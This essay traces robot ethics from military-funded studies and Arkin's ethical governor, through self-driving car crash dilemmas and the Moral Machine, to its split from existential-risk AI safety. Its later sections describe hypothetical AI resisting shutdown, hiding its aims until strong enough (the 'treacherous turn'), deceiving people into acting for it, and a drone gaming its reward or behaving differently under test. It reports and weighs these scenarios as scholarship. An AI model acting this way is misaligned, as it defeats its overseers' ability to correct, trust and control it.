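Much of the money for this early work came from the US military. The Office of Naval Research sponsored *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) under two awards. Lin and Abney were philosophers and Bekey was a roboticist, all at California Polytechnic State University. When the university released the report, it described it as a preliminary study of over 100 pages (Cal Poly, 2009). The report covers ways of programming ethics into robots, both "top-down", from explicit rules, and "bottom-up", from experience. It also covers just-war theory, legal responsibility, accidental deaths, the spread of the technology and robot rights, which the European Roadmap had put aside as premature two years earlier.

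Military sponsorship didn't keep critics away, and in a paper from the same project Lin and his co-authors thanked both Arkin and Asaro for discussions. But a navy that pays for a study of risk, ethics and design probably wants to know how to use robots acceptably more than whether to use them at all. The call for a ban came from outside the project, in September 2009, when Sharkey, Asaro, Sparrow and the physicist Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which proposed discussing a prohibition on armed autonomous systems. Sharkey was then working on a fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity.

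Arkin's governor was also a military project. He told Communications of the ACM, for *Ethical Robots*, that the Army Research Office had given him $300,000 over three years, which covered a survey of opinion in the first year, the design in the second and the prototype in the third. He called the project "a hard sell". The grant was far smaller than his earlier ones from the Defense Department, and he thought its size might reflect the department's level of enthusiasm. He submitted his final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), in September 2009. Asked whether the military would use the design, he said that researchers hand in their work and get "little or no feedback".

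No armed force is publicly known to have adopted it. In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, cited Arkin's work unfavorably in a report on autonomy. According to Sharkey, the board thought that treating machines as if they could reason about morality distracted people from writing good rules of engagement and from using the machines responsibly. Arkin told Robohub that his group had also applied the idea to health care, developing an "intervening ethical governor" for robots used there.

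## Self-driving cars and unavoidable crashes (2012–2018)

Like Arkin's governor for drones, a self-driving car about to crash follows rules that people wrote long beforehand. When a human driver swerves and hits a cyclist, people usually blame panic, but a self-driving car that swerves is carrying out instructions from someone who had months to think about them. The philosopher Patrick Lin (2016), who had co-written the Navy's study of military robots, thought that software that selects one kind of collision over another "very much resembles a targeting algorithm" (*Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*).

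The early debate about self-driving cars focused on crash dilemmas, where a car can't avoid harm and its software determines who gets hurt. Journalists usually called them trolley problems, after a thought experiment philosophers had debated since 1967.

### The trolley and the car

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram in an article about abortion. Its driver can stay on a track where five men are working or steer onto one where one man is working. Foot took it as obvious that he should steer towards the one man. She took it as equally obvious that a judge may not have an innocent man executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages, although the numbers are the same. She explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The tram driver will kill someone whatever he does, so he should kill as few as possible,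 but the judge would be killing one man to help others.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made that explanation harder to accept. She replaced the driver with a bystander standing next to a switch. If he does nothing, he lets five people die, but if he pulls the switch, he kills one, so Foot's rule seems to forbid pulling it. Most people think he may pull it anyway. Yet most also think it's wrong to push a fat man off a bridge to stop the trolley, even though that also kills one person and saves five. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is the problem of explaining this difference. It has no agreed solution, and Thomson eventually decided that the bystander shouldn't pull the switch.

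Noah Goodall, who worked at a transport research centre in Virginia, approached cars from the engineering side in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). He knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should crash, and he argued that even a perfect one would sometimes do so. For example, a car waiting at a red light with traffic on every side can't escape a distracted truck driver coming up behind it. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state, because a collision will happen whatever the machine does next. A robot can plan its path to avoid such states, but this isn't certain to work when the people and animals around it are unpredictable.

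Goodall's main example, which he adapted from the psychologist Gary Marcus, takes place on a two-lane bridge. An oncoming bus veers into the car's lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, for a moderate crash involving both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past. That avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course, but it probably won't, and then the two vehicles will collide at an offset, which is more dangerous than meeting head-on. A simple program would give each path X a score and choose the lowest:

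f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here x is a possible outcome of the path, P(x | X) is its probability, and s(x) is its severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head-on crash has a severity of 5, the offset crash has a severity of 8, and the bus has a 90% chance of staying where it is. Squeezing past then scores 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is worse than the head-on crash. Engineers can hope to estimate the probabilities from data, but nobody can score the severity of the plunge off the bridge without deciding how much the car's occupants count compared with the people on the bus. Goodall suggested starting with explicit rules, adding machine learning as it improved, and eventually requiring the software to explain its choices in ordinary language.

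Lin was more interested in the problems that remain even when a car calculates expected harm correctly. In one of his cases, a car has to hit either a motorcyclist wearing a helmet or one without. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a program that minimises expected harm steers the car into him. This penalises him for being careful, and if the policy became known, other riders might stop wearing helmets. In another, the car must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old woman. Many people would spare the girl, but Lin points out that the IEEE's code of ethics commits engineers not to discriminate by age.

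Lin also described a car on a cliff road that meets a school bus coming round the bend partly in its lane. The bus carries 28 children and a driver, and the car carries its owner. If each of these 30 people has the same chance p of dying in a collision, the expected number of deaths is 30p, against one certain death if the car drives off the cliff. Driving off the cliff therefore minimises expected deaths whenever p is above one in thirty. If the other vehicle is a car with five people in it, the threshold rises to one in six. If p is one in ten, software that minimises expected deaths would sacrifice the owner to avoid hitting the bus but not to avoid hitting the car. Lin accepted that a human driver might make the same sacrifice, but it troubled him that a machine would make it for an owner who had no idea this was possible.

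Lin was right that programmers and their companies can't plead a split-second reaction, as a frightened driver can. He also thought prosecutors might treat a death the programmers had planned for as premeditated homicide, and one they had overlooked as gross negligence. That seems too strong, because hardly anyone considers airbag designers murderers, even though airbags have killed some children while saving many more people.

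Whether a carmaker kills or lets die also depends on how much of the driving its software does. Lin imagined a person at the wheel who is about to run over five pedestrians when the crash-avoidance system takes over, swerves and kills one. If the system had done nothing, the carmaker would only have let the five die. The carmaker is therefore in the position of Thomson's bystander and may have legal reasons to prefer inaction. A car that drives itself for the whole trip is closer to Foot's tram driver. It was already heading for the five, so staying on course kills them, and the carmaker can't easily claim it only let them die.

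### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

A carmaker also needs an answer that customers will accept, whatever the right answer is. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) investigated this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, using six online surveys of 1,928 people, and *Science* published the work in 2016. The researchers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, paid them 25 cents each, and excluded those who failed an easy question about the scenario they had just read.

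In the opening survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They placed the most moral programming at a median of 85 on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). Another 451 people considered different numbers of pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

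Respondents were less favorable when asked about buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers. In one survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. In the next survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several types of software. The program that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 when respondents considered buying it.

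Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone wants other people's cars to minimise casualties but their own to protect them. Governments often deal with such conflicts by making the better behaviour compulsory, as with some childhood vaccinations, so the last two surveys asked about regulation, which most respondents opposed. The median likelihood of buying was 59 without a law requiring cars to minimise casualties and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of cars that crash less often.

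The conflict appeared in several differently worded surveys, so it is unlikely to come from one odd question. The evidence that it would delay adoption is weaker. Respondents were considering a car that nobody could buy yet, just after reading a scenario in which it killed them. Real buyers would probably hear much more about crash rates than about such dilemmas. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that public discussion was only beginning and that these opinions might not last. They also assumed that people would own the cars. A passenger who hails a driverless taxi doesn't choose its software and may never think about it.

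### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers then joined a larger group, which launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016. Visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part, in ten languages. Many shared their results on social media, which helps explain why so many people took part.

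Each session had 13 dilemmas in which the car either stayed on course or swerved, killing one group of up to five characters and sparing another. One dilemma was completely random. The other twelve came in pairs, and each pair focused on one contrast: men and women, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low status, humans and pets, or more and fewer lives. The software also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

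This randomness made it possible to separate the preferences. Someone who spares a young woman crossing on a green light might care about her age, her sex or the light. But over millions of random combinations, young characters are no more likely than old ones to be crossing legally, so any remaining difference in how often people spare them comes from age. The method is called conjoint analysis, and for each feature it gives a difference between two probabilities:

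ΔP = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. Because visitors had to spare one group or the other, this means they chose the young about three times out of four. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and young over old. Visitors also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly, and favoured pedestrians only slightly over passengers. Nearly half a million visitors filled in a questionnaire about themselves, and no group by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences.

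Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues used a clustering program to group the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three blocs by the similarity of their answers. The "Western" bloc contained North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" bloc included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" bloc consisted of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern bloc and stronger in the Southern bloc, where people also favoured women more and humans over pets less. Visitors from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. People in countries with more unequal incomes favoured high-status characters more.

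Forty million answers make the random error tiny, but they don't correct for bias in who chose to answer. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that their visitors selected themselves and that policymakers shouldn't treat the results as final. In their defence, they noted that the blocs roughly match established maps of world culture. This is decent evidence of real differences between countries, but much weaker evidence that a typical Indonesian or Brazilian would answer as the website's visitors did.

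A more serious problem was that the format didn't let visitors say that the car should ignore age or status, since every click killed one group. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this forced choice had produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. When they revised the format so that people could ask for equal treatment, most did. Although the car still has to go somewhere, software can treat people equally by ignoring their age and status, as Germany's ethics commission had already recommended in 2017. Awad and colleagues knew that their results on age conflicted with the German rule. They said that a government which gave children no priority would have to explain itself after the first death, but they didn't say that it should follow public opinion.

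### Does the dilemma help anyone design a car?

By 2018 many philosophers thought the comparison with trolley cases had gone too far. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, a 2016 article by Nyholm and Smids, identifies three differences between trolley cases and real crashes. The outcomes in a trolley case are certain, but a car can only estimate them. Trolley cases also leave out who caused the danger and who will be held responsible for the result, both of which matter after a real crash. Finally, a trolley case involves one person deciding on the spot, whereas many people with different interests help decide in advance how a car's software will respond.

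Uncertainty is a bigger problem for the Moral Machine than for Goodall's formula, which already includes probabilities. Visitors to the website knew for certain that one character was a doctor and another a criminal, and that whoever the car hit would die. A real car may detect only a shape that is probably a child but could be a bin bag. Awad and colleagues admitted that their assumptions were technologically unrealistic but said they needed them to keep the project manageable.

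The idea of one decisive moment is just as artificial. *The Folly of Trolleys*, an essay published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes driving as a sequence of uncertain decisions in changing conditions. A car that slowed down five seconds earlier because it couldn't see behind a parked van would never reach the dilemma. The dilemma also requires an odd degree of control, too little for the car to stop but enough for it to choose whom to hit.

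Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, pressed this point and concluded that a car facing such a choice should nearly always make its best emergency stop. Tyres have limited grip, and any grip used for turning isn't available for braking, so a car that swerves from one person towards another hits the second person faster than it would have hit the first. Goodall and Lin were partly right that braking isn't always best. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance a car needs to move sideways grows only in proportion to speed, so on a motorway a car can swerve around an obstacle that it couldn't stop for. But swerving into an empty lane poses no dilemma, and Davnall's argument works best in the cases people were debating, where somebody is standing in the other path.

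Defenders of the dilemma replied that it can be useful even if it is unrealistic. Lin compared it to sending spiders into orbit to study how they spin webs. The conditions are strange, but they isolate the variable. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, likewise argue that critics have to show a difference that matters morally. This seems right for Lin's helmet case, which reveals a flaw in the principle of minimising expected harm. The flaw remains when the car is only 70% sure about the helmet. But the argument is a poor defence of surveys that collect verdicts on invented crashes and offer them as material for policy.

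Engineers most often objected that such dilemmas are rare. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* relays a calculation in reply. By some estimates, people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so if a dilemma arose only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. That frequency is made up, and nobody has measured the real one. As Awad and colleagues remark, drivers who die can't report whether they faced a dilemma, and survivors may not have noticed. Still, 1,000 cases would be few compared with the more than one million road deaths worldwide each year. Dilemmas at that rate would deserve some thought from carmakers but would hardly dominate the ethics of driving.

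Bonnefon and colleagues had a better reply, which was that the software has a policy for such crashes even if none ever happens. A car that always brakes in a straight line has a policy, and so does one whose designers never considered the matter. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't mean that designers must choose a policy that ranks people.

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher then at Stanford, thought that extreme cases distracted people from harder questions about ordinary ones, such as how a car should approach a crosswalk, where a small change affects every pedestrian in a city. He also saw these as political questions, because a rule for all cars, unlike one person's choice in a trolley problem, has to be acceptable to people with different moral views. The Moral Machine's creators would have agreed with much of that, since they built the site so that engineers and ethicists wouldn't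 decide alone. They and Himmelreich differed over whether votes on imaginary crashes were a good way to start.

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues went further than other critics, calling the dilemmas "too contrived to be of practical use" and saying that nobody should use them to inform engineering or policy. A year later, according to a summary by Inside Autonomous Vehicles, De Freitas and a group that included engineers proposed judging cars by whether their driving is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. These criteria are also vague, but a tester can at least judge a car against them by watching it on a normal street.

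Whitmore, Samaras and colleagues (2022), in *Engineers' Roles and Responsibilities in Automated Vehicle Ethics*, call the trolley problem "hypothetical, simplistic, and overused" but credit it with making people notice the ethics of automated vehicles at all. They also found that the technical side of the literature was still mainly about crashes, vehicle software and hardware. Attention to such dilemmas may have left less for other subjects.

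### What carmakers and developers said

People at Google mostly dismissed the problem, though they revealed parts of a policy in doing so. In 2014 Sebastian Thrun, the founder of the company's X laboratory, said that if the car couldn't avoid a collision, "it would go for the smaller thing" (quoted in the blog Ethics Alarms, 2017). This makes sense for the people inside the car, but Lin objected that the smaller thing could be a baby stroller.

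In December 2015, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, called the trolley problem "a fun problem for philosophers to think about", according to the Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'*, and said that human drivers don't reason like that in real time. The car couldn't judge one person's worth against another's, such as a convict's against a nun's. But it gave the highest priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and then things that don't move. Thrun's rule and Urmson's can conflict, because a cyclist is smaller than a van. Urmson's ranking is also an ethical policy, and a fairly sensible one, since it puts the least protected people first. It needs only categories that a car can plausibly detect.

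In August 2016 another engineer at X, Andrew Chatham, said that the team had never encountered a trolley problem in millions of miles of driving. In Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016), he explained that a car facing one would usually have made a mistake a few seconds earlier. He said the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'", because the car knows most about what is directly in front of it and has more precise control when braking than when swerving. Davnall later reached the same conclusion. The absence of trolley problems from the team's driving record is less informative, because something that happens once in a billion miles could easily not occur in a few million.

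Mercedes-Benz had the most trouble. In July 2016 one of its safety engineers, Jochen Haab, conceded in Carsales' *Autonomous car deaths "inevitable"* (2016) that some people would still die once cars drove themselves. That caused little controversy, but at the Paris Motor Show that autumn, Christoph von Hugo, the company's manager of driver assistance and active safety, told Car and Driver, "Save the one in the car." Morris (2016), in Fortune, took this to mean that future Mercedes cars would protect their occupants even if pedestrians died as a result, as did many other outlets.

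Von Hugo's full remark was more careful than the headlines. He said that if all you know for sure is that you can prevent one death, then that is your first priority. This can be read as a point about uncertainty. A car has some control over what happens to its occupants and much less over what happens to everyone else, so it can protect its occupants more reliably. He also said that 99% of the engineering work went into keeping cars out of such situations.

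Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz, issued a correction within about a week, which Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* prints in full. The company said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, that choosing one person over another was illegal in Germany, and that it had made no decision in favour of occupants. It also said that the press had misquoted it and left out some of von Hugo's words. The quotation was probably accurate, even if some of the context was missing, because Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* contains the same sentences and attributes the policy to executives who had spoken to the magazine.

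Jalopnik thought either choice would hurt Mercedes. A luxury brand that put its owners first would look monstrous, and one that put pedestrians first would be asking customers to buy a car that might kill them. Bonnefon and colleagues had found the same conflict in their surveys. Daimler promised the highest possible safety for all road users and a driving strategy that avoided dilemmas. It said it would follow the law and whatever society found acceptable, but gave no rule for what the car would do if it couldn't avoid a dilemma.

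## How robot ethics and existential-risk AI safety grew apart (2014–2026)

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI much more capable than people might take control of the world and perhaps kill everyone in it. This worry drew far more attention than the trolley problems carmakers were being asked about. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning. According to Prescott (2015), in *Why artificial intelligence isn’t a threat to humankind*, Hawking's upgraded speech system had surprised him by anticipating what he was trying to say. The founders of roboethics had avoided the subject by looking only ten years ahead, but people in the field now had to take a position on it. Several well-known roboticists said the danger was imaginary or centuries away.

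### The argument for existential risk

The idea is much older than Bostrom's book. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold "supremacy over the world", and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that we should expect them to "take control". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen. A machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and the process would repeat in an "intelligence explosion". *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) quotes Good's proviso that the machine would have to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

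In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who works mostly on safety, summarizes the modern argument. It begins with the claim that people can build a machine vastly better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world. Evolution produced the human brain by a crude search, and Häggström thinks it would be "bizarre" if that search had happened to find the best possible design. Engineers can imitate the search and use the brain as a template. The brain shows only that matter can be as clever as a person, which is less than the argument needs. But nothing suggests that human ability is a ceiling, and computers passed it long ago in arithmetic and chess.

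The next step in the argument is that such a machine could arrive fairly soon. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra compared trends in computing with estimates of how much computation the brain does, and her median date was about thirty years away. By 2024, Häggström writes, people in and around the leading AI companies often expected it within ten years. He thinks the most important skill is AI research itself, because an AI that did it better than people would start Good's explosion.

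Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine might not share our goals. His best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which sacrifices humanity to make more of them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that an AI intelligent enough to do that would work out that it was wrong. Häggström replied that the AI might not share the value that makes it wrong to us.

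That reply seems correct, but the thesis shows only that a brilliant machine could have terrible goals. To argue that such goals are likely, Häggström adds that only a tiny fraction of all possible goals give human welfare any priority. But developers train models on human writing and correct them with human feedback, which may bring the models' goals much closer to human values than random goals would be. Whether they come close enough is probably the most uncertain part of the argument.

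According to the instrumental convergence thesis, even a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous, because a few intermediate goals help with nearly any final one. For example, a delivery robot that plans far ahead and whose only goal is to deliver parcels would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or giving it a different goal, since either could prevent future deliveries. It would also have a reason to acquire more money, computing power and vans. None of this requires the robot to hate people or fear death. Bostrom added that such a system would do best to hide its aims until it was strong enough to win, which he called the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a system is safe.

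The system also does not have to be a robot. Häggström points out that an AI without a body could deceive or persuade people to act for it. This helps explain why researchers worried about machines taking over have said so little about robotics.

The conclusion follows only if all four claims hold. Someone who gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that all four hold at one in sixteen, or about 6%. That is a very high risk of extinction, even though 6% would be low for a prediction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a similar figure from a survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

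### Why a conscience might not help

In a 2013 paper subtitled "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach", the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that a machine that reasoned about ethics as well as people do would still not be safe, because people disagree about what is right and those who understand morality well still do terrible things. He called instead for "safety engineering", in which developers would confine intelligent machines while studying them and try to build systems that could prove they were still safe after rewriting their own code.

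Veruggio and his colleagues had also declined to give robots an ethics of their own, but only because they wanted society to settle engineers' duties first. Yampolskiy declined because he thought moral reasoning was too weak a safeguard for a machine more capable than its makers. That argument is less persuasive for a hospital robot, because a nurse can unplug it.

But coding a moral rule is harder than it looks, even for simple robots. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol who had helped to draft the British Principles of Robotics, built a robot that followed part of Asimov's first law, which he describes in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025). Every half second, the robot simulated about 30 possible next actions and predicted the result of each for itself and for a second robot that stood in for a person. It scored the results from 0 (completely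 safe) to 10 (very dangerous). A collision scored only 4, so the robot would bump into the "person" to keep it out of a danger zone that represented a hole in the ground.

With one "person" to save, the robot succeeded on every run. When Winfield added another, it often dithered, because it reconsidered its choice every half second. On one run it could easily have reached one of them, but it let both fall into the hole. A programmer could fix this by making the robot stick to its first decision for a while. But the robot failed in a test with only three robots and a hole, while following a rule that everyone involved would have endorsed.

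Winfield concluded that machine ethics was still basic research by a very small community, and that robot ethics was much more urgent because driverless cars, care robots and smart toys were arriving quickly.

### What the roboticists said

The Australian roboticist Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he used the Roomba to argue that people should relax about malevolent AI. He wrote that the Roomba might have more will of its own than any other robot, yet it didn't know that people existed. He argued that a malevolent AI would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them. Brooks thought each of these was much harder than landing an aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only just managed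 after a century of flight. With spectacular luck, he thought, thirty years might produce an AI with the "intentionality of a lizard", but he expected the whole task to take centuries.

Brooks's scepticism has held up much better for robots than for software. In the summer of 2026 he reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around just about any American home. He doesn't expect a robot that seems as attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. But language models now hold long conversations about human motives and work through long tasks on a computer, which is well beyond what a lizard can do. Brooks warned in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that words such as "think" and "intelligence" pack many meanings together. That warning is still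 useful, but it also applies to judging machines by what they do badly, because one that can't manage stairs may still be very persuasive.

The existential-risk argument also doesn't require malevolence, which was the focus of Brooks's reply. The paperclip AI isn't evil, and the delivery robot's only goal is to deliver parcels. And if Häggström is right that an AI could get people to do its physical work, it wouldn't need dexterous hands.

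Winfield objected that the subject wasted people's attention. *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (Winfield, 2014) asks readers to imagine that someone might invent faster-than-light travel in the next hundred years. Winfield argued that a vivid list of ways to misuse it would soon lead them to demand a halt to the research and forget about climate change. The comparison shows well how a frightening story can make an unlikely event feel likely, but it fits AI less well. No known object travels faster than light, whereas human brains prove that at least human-level intelligence is possible, and companies are spending heavily to build it.

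The neglected dangers Winfield named were man-made climate change and bioterrorism, not badly designed robots. Baum observes that, for people who care most about humanity's long-term future, AI competes for attention with global warming and nuclear war. Winfield was therefore judging how probable a danger was, which those people could have recognised as the kind of question they ask themselves.

He has not changed his mind. In *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017), a debate published by Robohub, he called out-of-control superintelligence a "fantasy" suited to pub conversation, and said that robotics needed old-fashioned, rather dull safety engineering. In 2025 he told a science café in Swindon that he feared "human stupidity much more than artificial intelligence". He also worried in that talk about AI's energy and water use, and about the low-paid workers who label its training data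 and screen violent content.

Joanna Bryson, who also helped write the British Principles, objected to the claim that AI was "going to take over" in The Observer's *Artificial intelligence can scientists stop negative outcomes* (2015). She said it was wrong to think of AI as alien, and that what mattered was whether people could keep regulating themselves, as they had to with nuclear weapons. Her objection fits the Principles' insistence that humans are the responsible agents, since the claim that AI will take over leaves out engineers, companies and governments. Noel Sharkey had made a similar complaint about Arkin's talk of "guilt" in a weapon.

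Worrying about losing control of AI need not excuse anyone, however. A company that builds a system it can't control is responsible for building it, just as an officer is responsible for sending out a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict. Robot ethicists who accept Matthias's responsibility gap already agree that makers can't always foresee what a learning machine will do. They disagree with existential-risk researchers mostly about how much power such a machine could gain.

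Some critics took a position in between. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop agreed with Hawking that the widespread use of autonomous machines was an existential danger, but thought he was wrong to worry about machines outsmarting humanity. Bishop put his hopes in AI with people in the loop.

Häggström complains that AI ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain where the argument fails. This is unfair to Brooks and Winfield, who did give reasons, but it is a better criticism of people who simply call the subject science fiction. He points out that a person in 1920 would have said the same about a moon landing in 1969.

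### One drone, two sets of questions

The two fields differ in more than their view of superintelligence.

| | Robot ethics | Existential-risk AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | Careless design, sale or use of a machine that has limited abilities | A very capable system that pursues a goal its makers didn't intend |
| Scale | The people near the machine, or the civilians in a war | Everyone alive, and future generations |
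| Time | Machines in use or expected within about ten years | From today's models to far more capable ones, perhaps within years |
| Who must act | Engineers, manufacturers, buyers, armed forces and regulators | The few companies that build the most capable models, and governments that could restrain them |
| Evidence | Crashes, strikes, legal cases and surveys | Theoretical arguments, forecasts and experiments on current models |
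| Remedies | Standards, registration, data recorders, accident investigation, liability, limits on weapons | Alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities, ways to inspect and contain models, slower development |
| Funders and institutions | Public research councils, armed forces and engineers' standards bodies | Philanthropists, specialised institutes and AI companies |

The most awkward difference between the two fields is in the evidence they can use. Robot ethicists can study a crash and recommend changes before the next one, but existential-risk researchers can't wait for a first catastrophe. They have to reason from theory and from smaller failures that may not resemble it. Critics can fairly call this speculative, but requiring direct evidence would mean that any warning came too late.

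Judged by their funding, neither field looks more independent than the other. Military sponsors paid for some of the best-known early work on armed robots, and AI companies now employ many of the people who study whether their products are dangerous. Open Philanthropy was the main philanthropic supporter of work on advanced AI in the late 2010s. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes its stated preference for developments that "would affect more people and more deeply". A funder with that preference will tend not to support work such as a study of delivery robots on pavements.

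Suppose an armed drone's software labels a farmer's lorry as a rocket launcher, with confidence above the set threshold, and the drone destroys it. A robot ethicist would ask who approved the drone for use in farming country, whether anyone had tested it on lorries, and how long the operator had to object. The ethicist would also want someone to answer to the farmer's family, and an independent body to examine a record of what the drone detected. Winfield has argued for this kind of record and investigation for driverless cars, modelled on the investigation of air accidents.

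Someone working on machine ethics would look at the rules in the drone's software. Arkin's governor would probably have allowed this attack, because the recognition system reported high confidence. An AI ethicist might ask whose lorries were missing from the training pictures, and whether the errors mostly affected one region or group of people.

An existential-risk researcher would probably find the mistake unremarkable, since mislabelling an object involves no planning. The cause might be more interesting. Winfield describes a network that learned to identify wolves by the snow in their photographs, and then labelled a bear in the snow as a wolf. Perhaps the drone had similarly learned to recognise dirt tracks rather than launchers. Or perhaps its developers had rewarded it for destroying launchers, and it had learned to count more things as launchers because that earned more reward. The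 researcher would also want to know whether the drone behaved better when it could tell that it was being tested, whether it would obey a recall order, and what would happen if an army installed the same software in ten thousand drones and let it plan the campaign.

Both sets of questions are worth asking, and an investigator would need the same log to answer most of them. But only the robot ethicist's questions would help the farmer's family, and those questions would be worth asking even if AI never became more capable.

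### "Near-term" and "long-term"

In the late 2010s, people usually described the division as one of time frame. Baum called those who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI "presentists", and those who wanted to focus on AI that might transform the world "futurists". He counted Arkin's work on military robots as presentist.

Baum observes that futurists who worry about society start with a concern for all future lives and look for whatever could affect those lives most. They came to AI almost by accident and would leave it if something else mattered more. Presentists start with existing AI and ask what it does to people. So philosophers and cosmologists became futurists in unusual numbers, while most working engineers were presentists. The futurists' reasoning can seem harsh. Baum's example is software that contributes to longer prison sentences for black Americans. A strict futurist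 may set this problem aside because of the same principle of equality that makes others object to it. If every life counts equally, the far more numerous people of the future outweigh everyone now in prison.

He proposed a different division, between researchers who pursue AI for its intellectual interest and those who care about its effects on society. This fits robotics fairly well. Robot ethicists and existential-risk researchers have more in common with each other than with the roboticists Cerqui met at Sanremo in 2004, who considered their work strictly technical and ethics no concern of theirs.

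Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the split between the camps a mistake. They thought that people worried about the distant future should take an interest in policies and collaborations set up for today's problems, because these could shape what happens later, and that people working on present problems could use the long-term camp's forecasting.

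Prunkl and Whittlestone went further, finding that "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up at least four things: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects reach, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. They list self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons among the usual examples of near-term issues. A car crash is near-term by all four measures, but autonomous weapons are harder to classify. Although armies can build them with current technology, an arms race could last for decades, its course is hard to predict, and it could affect whole populations.

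The label has also led people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warning by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never said it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

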